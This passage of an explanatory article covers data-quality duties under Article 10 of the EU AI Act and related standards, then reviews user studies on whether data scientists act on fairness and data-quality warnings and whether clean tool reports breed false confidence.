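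Companies also have to examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take steps to prevent these biases and must identify any gaps in the data that keep them from complying.

The test depends on the system's intended purpose, which fits the idea of quality as fitness for use. The data must reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. Spanish loan records might be representative enough for a bank in Spain but not for one in Finland. Article 10 sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum distance from the population, a coverage threshold or a permitted error rate. A company therefore has to choose its own metrics and acceptance criteria and be ready to defend them.

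Article 10 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring or lending. It will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Companies that break the rules for providers of high-risk systems, which include Article 10, risk a fine, which Owotogbe and colleagues say can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

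The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards meant to make the test measurable. The most relevant drafts are prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283, on managing bias. Delays in writing the standards were a major reason for postponing the law. Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has listed one in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

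The ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards already defines measures of data quality for machine learning, including completeness and representativeness. Agreed formulas would at least stop companies from picking whichever version of a metric makes their data look best. But they don't determine what value is good enough, because that depends on the task, so a standard can more easily prescribe how to choose and justify a threshold than the threshold itself.

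### Do people act on warnings?

A score or a legal duty improves a model only if someone changes what they do, and people may ignore warnings about their data. Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, using an extension for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code in small steps. The extension, Retrograde, tracks the user's code and shows warnings as orange alerts in the margin, which the user can open or ignore.

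Three kinds of alert concern the data. They flag columns that contain protected attributes, missing values associated with those attributes, and other columns that correlate with the attributes and could act as proxies for them. Two more kinds concern the trained model. One compares its errors across groups, and the other shows how its predictions change when the inputs change slightly.

Harrison and colleagues recruited 51 data scientists and paid each of them $80 for about two hours' work. They asked the participants to build a model that would approve or reject loan applications with no human oversight. The instructions didn't mention fairness. The researchers had invented the data and planted problems in it. In the data, past lenders had approved 60 percent of white applicants and 13 percent of black applicants, and income was often missing for women with approved loans. Seventeen participants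 saw alerts throughout the task, 17 saw them only near the end, when choosing a final model, and 17 never saw any.

| | Alerts throughout | Alerts near the end | No alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender to make predictions | 5 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Used ZIP code | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Deleted all incomplete rows | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Filled in missing values | 8 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
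| Average gap in F1 between racial groups | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Would not be comfortable deploying the model | 65% | 76% | 47% |

The clearest difference is in the use of race and gender. If alerts had no effect, a difference as large as 5 versus 12 would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Harrison and colleagues didn't run such tests because the groups were so small. With this many outcomes, one could easily differ by chance. But many participants said they made their choices because of the alerts, which makes a real effect more likely. The differences for ZIP codes and missing values are too small to mean much by themselves.

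The timing of alerts seems to matter. Participants who got them near the end could still remove race from their models, but most didn't. One explained that the alerts "only popped up at the end". This supports checking data before training, because people are more willing to change a decision before they have built on it.

It is less clear that the alerts would have led to fairer loans. The invented lenders had never used race directly. The disparity came from other attributes that differed by race, such as income, so deleting the race column would not remove it. The F1 scores have a similar limitation, because they measure how well a model reproduces past decisions. A model that copied every past decision would have a perfect F1 score for every group and would still approve 60 percent of white applicants and 13 percent of black applicants. The alerts changed what people did, but people still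 had to recognize that the labels were the problem.

Many participants didn't know how to respond to the alerts. Of those who saw alerts throughout, 14 of 17 felt limited or stuck, compared with 8 of the 17 who saw none. One said that the alert about missing data for women was hard to act on. Another knew that using race and gender was a problem but kept them because they made the model more accurate. Harrison and colleagues had chosen not to give instructions because the right response depends on why a pattern exists.

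#### A story against a toolkit

In a newer trial, *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether motivation alone is enough. They recruited 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience. Each built two models at least a day apart, one with the German loan records and the other with census data on income. They all built the first model without help. For the second, six first read a short text about unfairness, which in the loan task described how lenders had treated women. The other six used Aequitas, an open-source toolkit that measures a trained model's errors for different groups.

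The researchers counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person followed, such as handling missing values or comparing several models. They measured fairness by dividing the false discovery rate (the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong) for the disadvantaged group by the rate for the other group. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

| | Before the text | After the text | Before Aequitas | With Aequitas |
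|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible practices, out of 12 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Ratio of false discovery rates | 2.05 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Accuracy | 59% | 60% | 61% | 58% |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Nobody checked a model for bias in the first session. In the second, four of the six people who had read the text did, as did all six people with Aequitas, whose task included using it. The improvement in fairness was statistically significant with Aequitas but not with the text. Reading about unfairness seems to have made people try harder, while the toolkit showed them where the errors were but took more mental effort to use.

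These results are promising but weak. The session without help always came first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The German loan records also can't support a comparison of men and women. Dong and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy but acknowledge that the study was too small to rule one out. The accuracy figures are also strangely low. In the standard versions of these datasets, always predicting the more common outcome is right about 70 percent of the time for the loans and 76 percent for the incomes.

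The trial also provides little evidence about checks on data, because Aequitas audits models. Among the six Aequitas users, the number who compared subgroups in the data rose from one to four, but the number who examined the data's general properties fell from three to two.

#### Acting on a warning in the wrong way

Earlier research suggests that people often choose the quickest response to a fairness problem. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked 11 people who worked with machine learning to think aloud as they tried two toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. All had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used such a toolkit. Their task was to predict which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring.

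Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes, and none of the seven considered whether other columns might be proxies for them. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through the implications of choosing a particular fairness metric or sensitive attribute.

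Five of the seven people who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, switched to sorting students into categories after noticing that the toolkits supported this better. A developer who changes the task in this way may get a good score on one that isn't useful to anyone.

Deng and colleagues also surveyed people in the industry. Of the 24 who answered a question about fixing fairness problems, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution. Only 5 of 31 said their organization had a defined process for dealing with fairness. These respondents had volunteered for a survey on the subject, so the industry as a whole may well do worse.

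Taken together, the studies suggest that people act on some warnings, and do so more when the warnings arrive early. But they tend to make the simplest change, which is often to delete a column.

### Does a clean report give false assurance?

The opposite worry is that people will trust a dataset too much if a tool finds nothing wrong with it. The best test would give two groups the same data, with a flaw that the tool can't detect, but show only one group the tool's clean report. The researchers would then count how many people in each group found the flaw. None of these studies ran such a test. In the Retrograde experiment, for example, the data contained planted problems, so there was always something to report.

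Harrison and colleagues searched the code of the 34 participants in the experiment who saw late alerts or none. Almost all had looked for missing values, but nobody had checked whether these were associated with race or gender, or calculated a model's errors separately for each group. Users are therefore unlikely to find such a problem on their own if a tool doesn't flag it.

Tools that provide quick answers may also discourage people from investigating further. In *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021), 12 students looked for sources of bias in well-known datasets, including COMPAS. Each student used two of three tools. AI Fairness 360 gives results directly. With Silva, users explore a diagram of how attributes may influence one another and test their own ideas. Google's What-If Tool falls between the two.

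Students considered an average of 5.4 hypotheses with Silva, 3.9 with the What-If Tool and 2 with AI Fairness 360. The paper reports that they also made fewer mistakes with Silva, but its definition of the error measure is contradictory. Its evidence from an earlier comparison of Silva and AI Fairness 360 is clearer. Among people who changed their minds after using a tool, those using Silva correctly identified an average of 0.53 of the accepted biases, compared with 0.07 for AI Fairness 360. Both figures are poor, and the researchers had helped develop Silva.

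Students often preferred the tools that automated more of the work. One liked AI Fairness 360 because "it just told me the results". But only 3 of the 12 were satisfied with the automatic results, so preferring quick answers doesn't prove that people believe them.

The DataPilot study provides more direct evidence about confidence. Its 36 participants chose columns from a table of online shopping data and used them to build charts. Twelve saw no scores, 12 saw quality scores, and 12 saw quality scores along with how often earlier participants had used each column. On average, 60 percent of the columns people chose were green in the group without scores, 74 percent in the group with quality scores, and 77 percent in the group with both quality and usage information. Median confidence in the three groups, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.5, 5 and 5.5, respectively.

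Narechania and colleagues call a selection "effective" if its scores are high, and they didn't ask experts to judge the charts. Participants became more confident, but there is no evidence that their analysis was better. One participant said that users who don't write code could "rely on the green attributes", but another pointed out that data may be missing for a reason, which a quality score doesn't show.

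Retrograde had the opposite effect on confidence. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw alerts thought that their model was the best possible with the data, compared with nearly half of those who saw none. People seem to become more cautious when a report lists problems and more confident when it shows green marks. If so, a good score may falsely reassure them when the data has a flaw that the tool can't detect. A report could reduce this danger by listing the checks that nobody ran next to the results.

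People can also be overconfident without any report. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google who worked on data for language models. All ten considered data quality a top priority, but they shared no definition of it and no tools for assessing it beyond spreadsheets and their own code. They all judged data partly by looking through a few examples in a spreadsheet, and one described reading the first ten and perhaps some from the middle.

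Looking at ten examples is a weak check for uncommon problems. If 1 percent of the examples have a fault, a random sample of ten will miss it about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). The first ten may be even less informative, since neighboring examples often come from the same source. Several people admitted that they relied on intuition, and the researchers warn that this makes it easy to see only what one expects.

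Dividing the work between teams adds to the risk. One model developer said that his team assumed the data team had "fixed everything", and looked at the data only if the trained model behaved strangely. Another person said that different teams contribute parts of a dataset and that nobody really reviews the whole. These accounts come from ten 30-minute interviews at one company, and practices may have changed since. But they show how a team can approve a dataset when nobody has set an acceptance criterion and each person believes that somebody else has checked the data.
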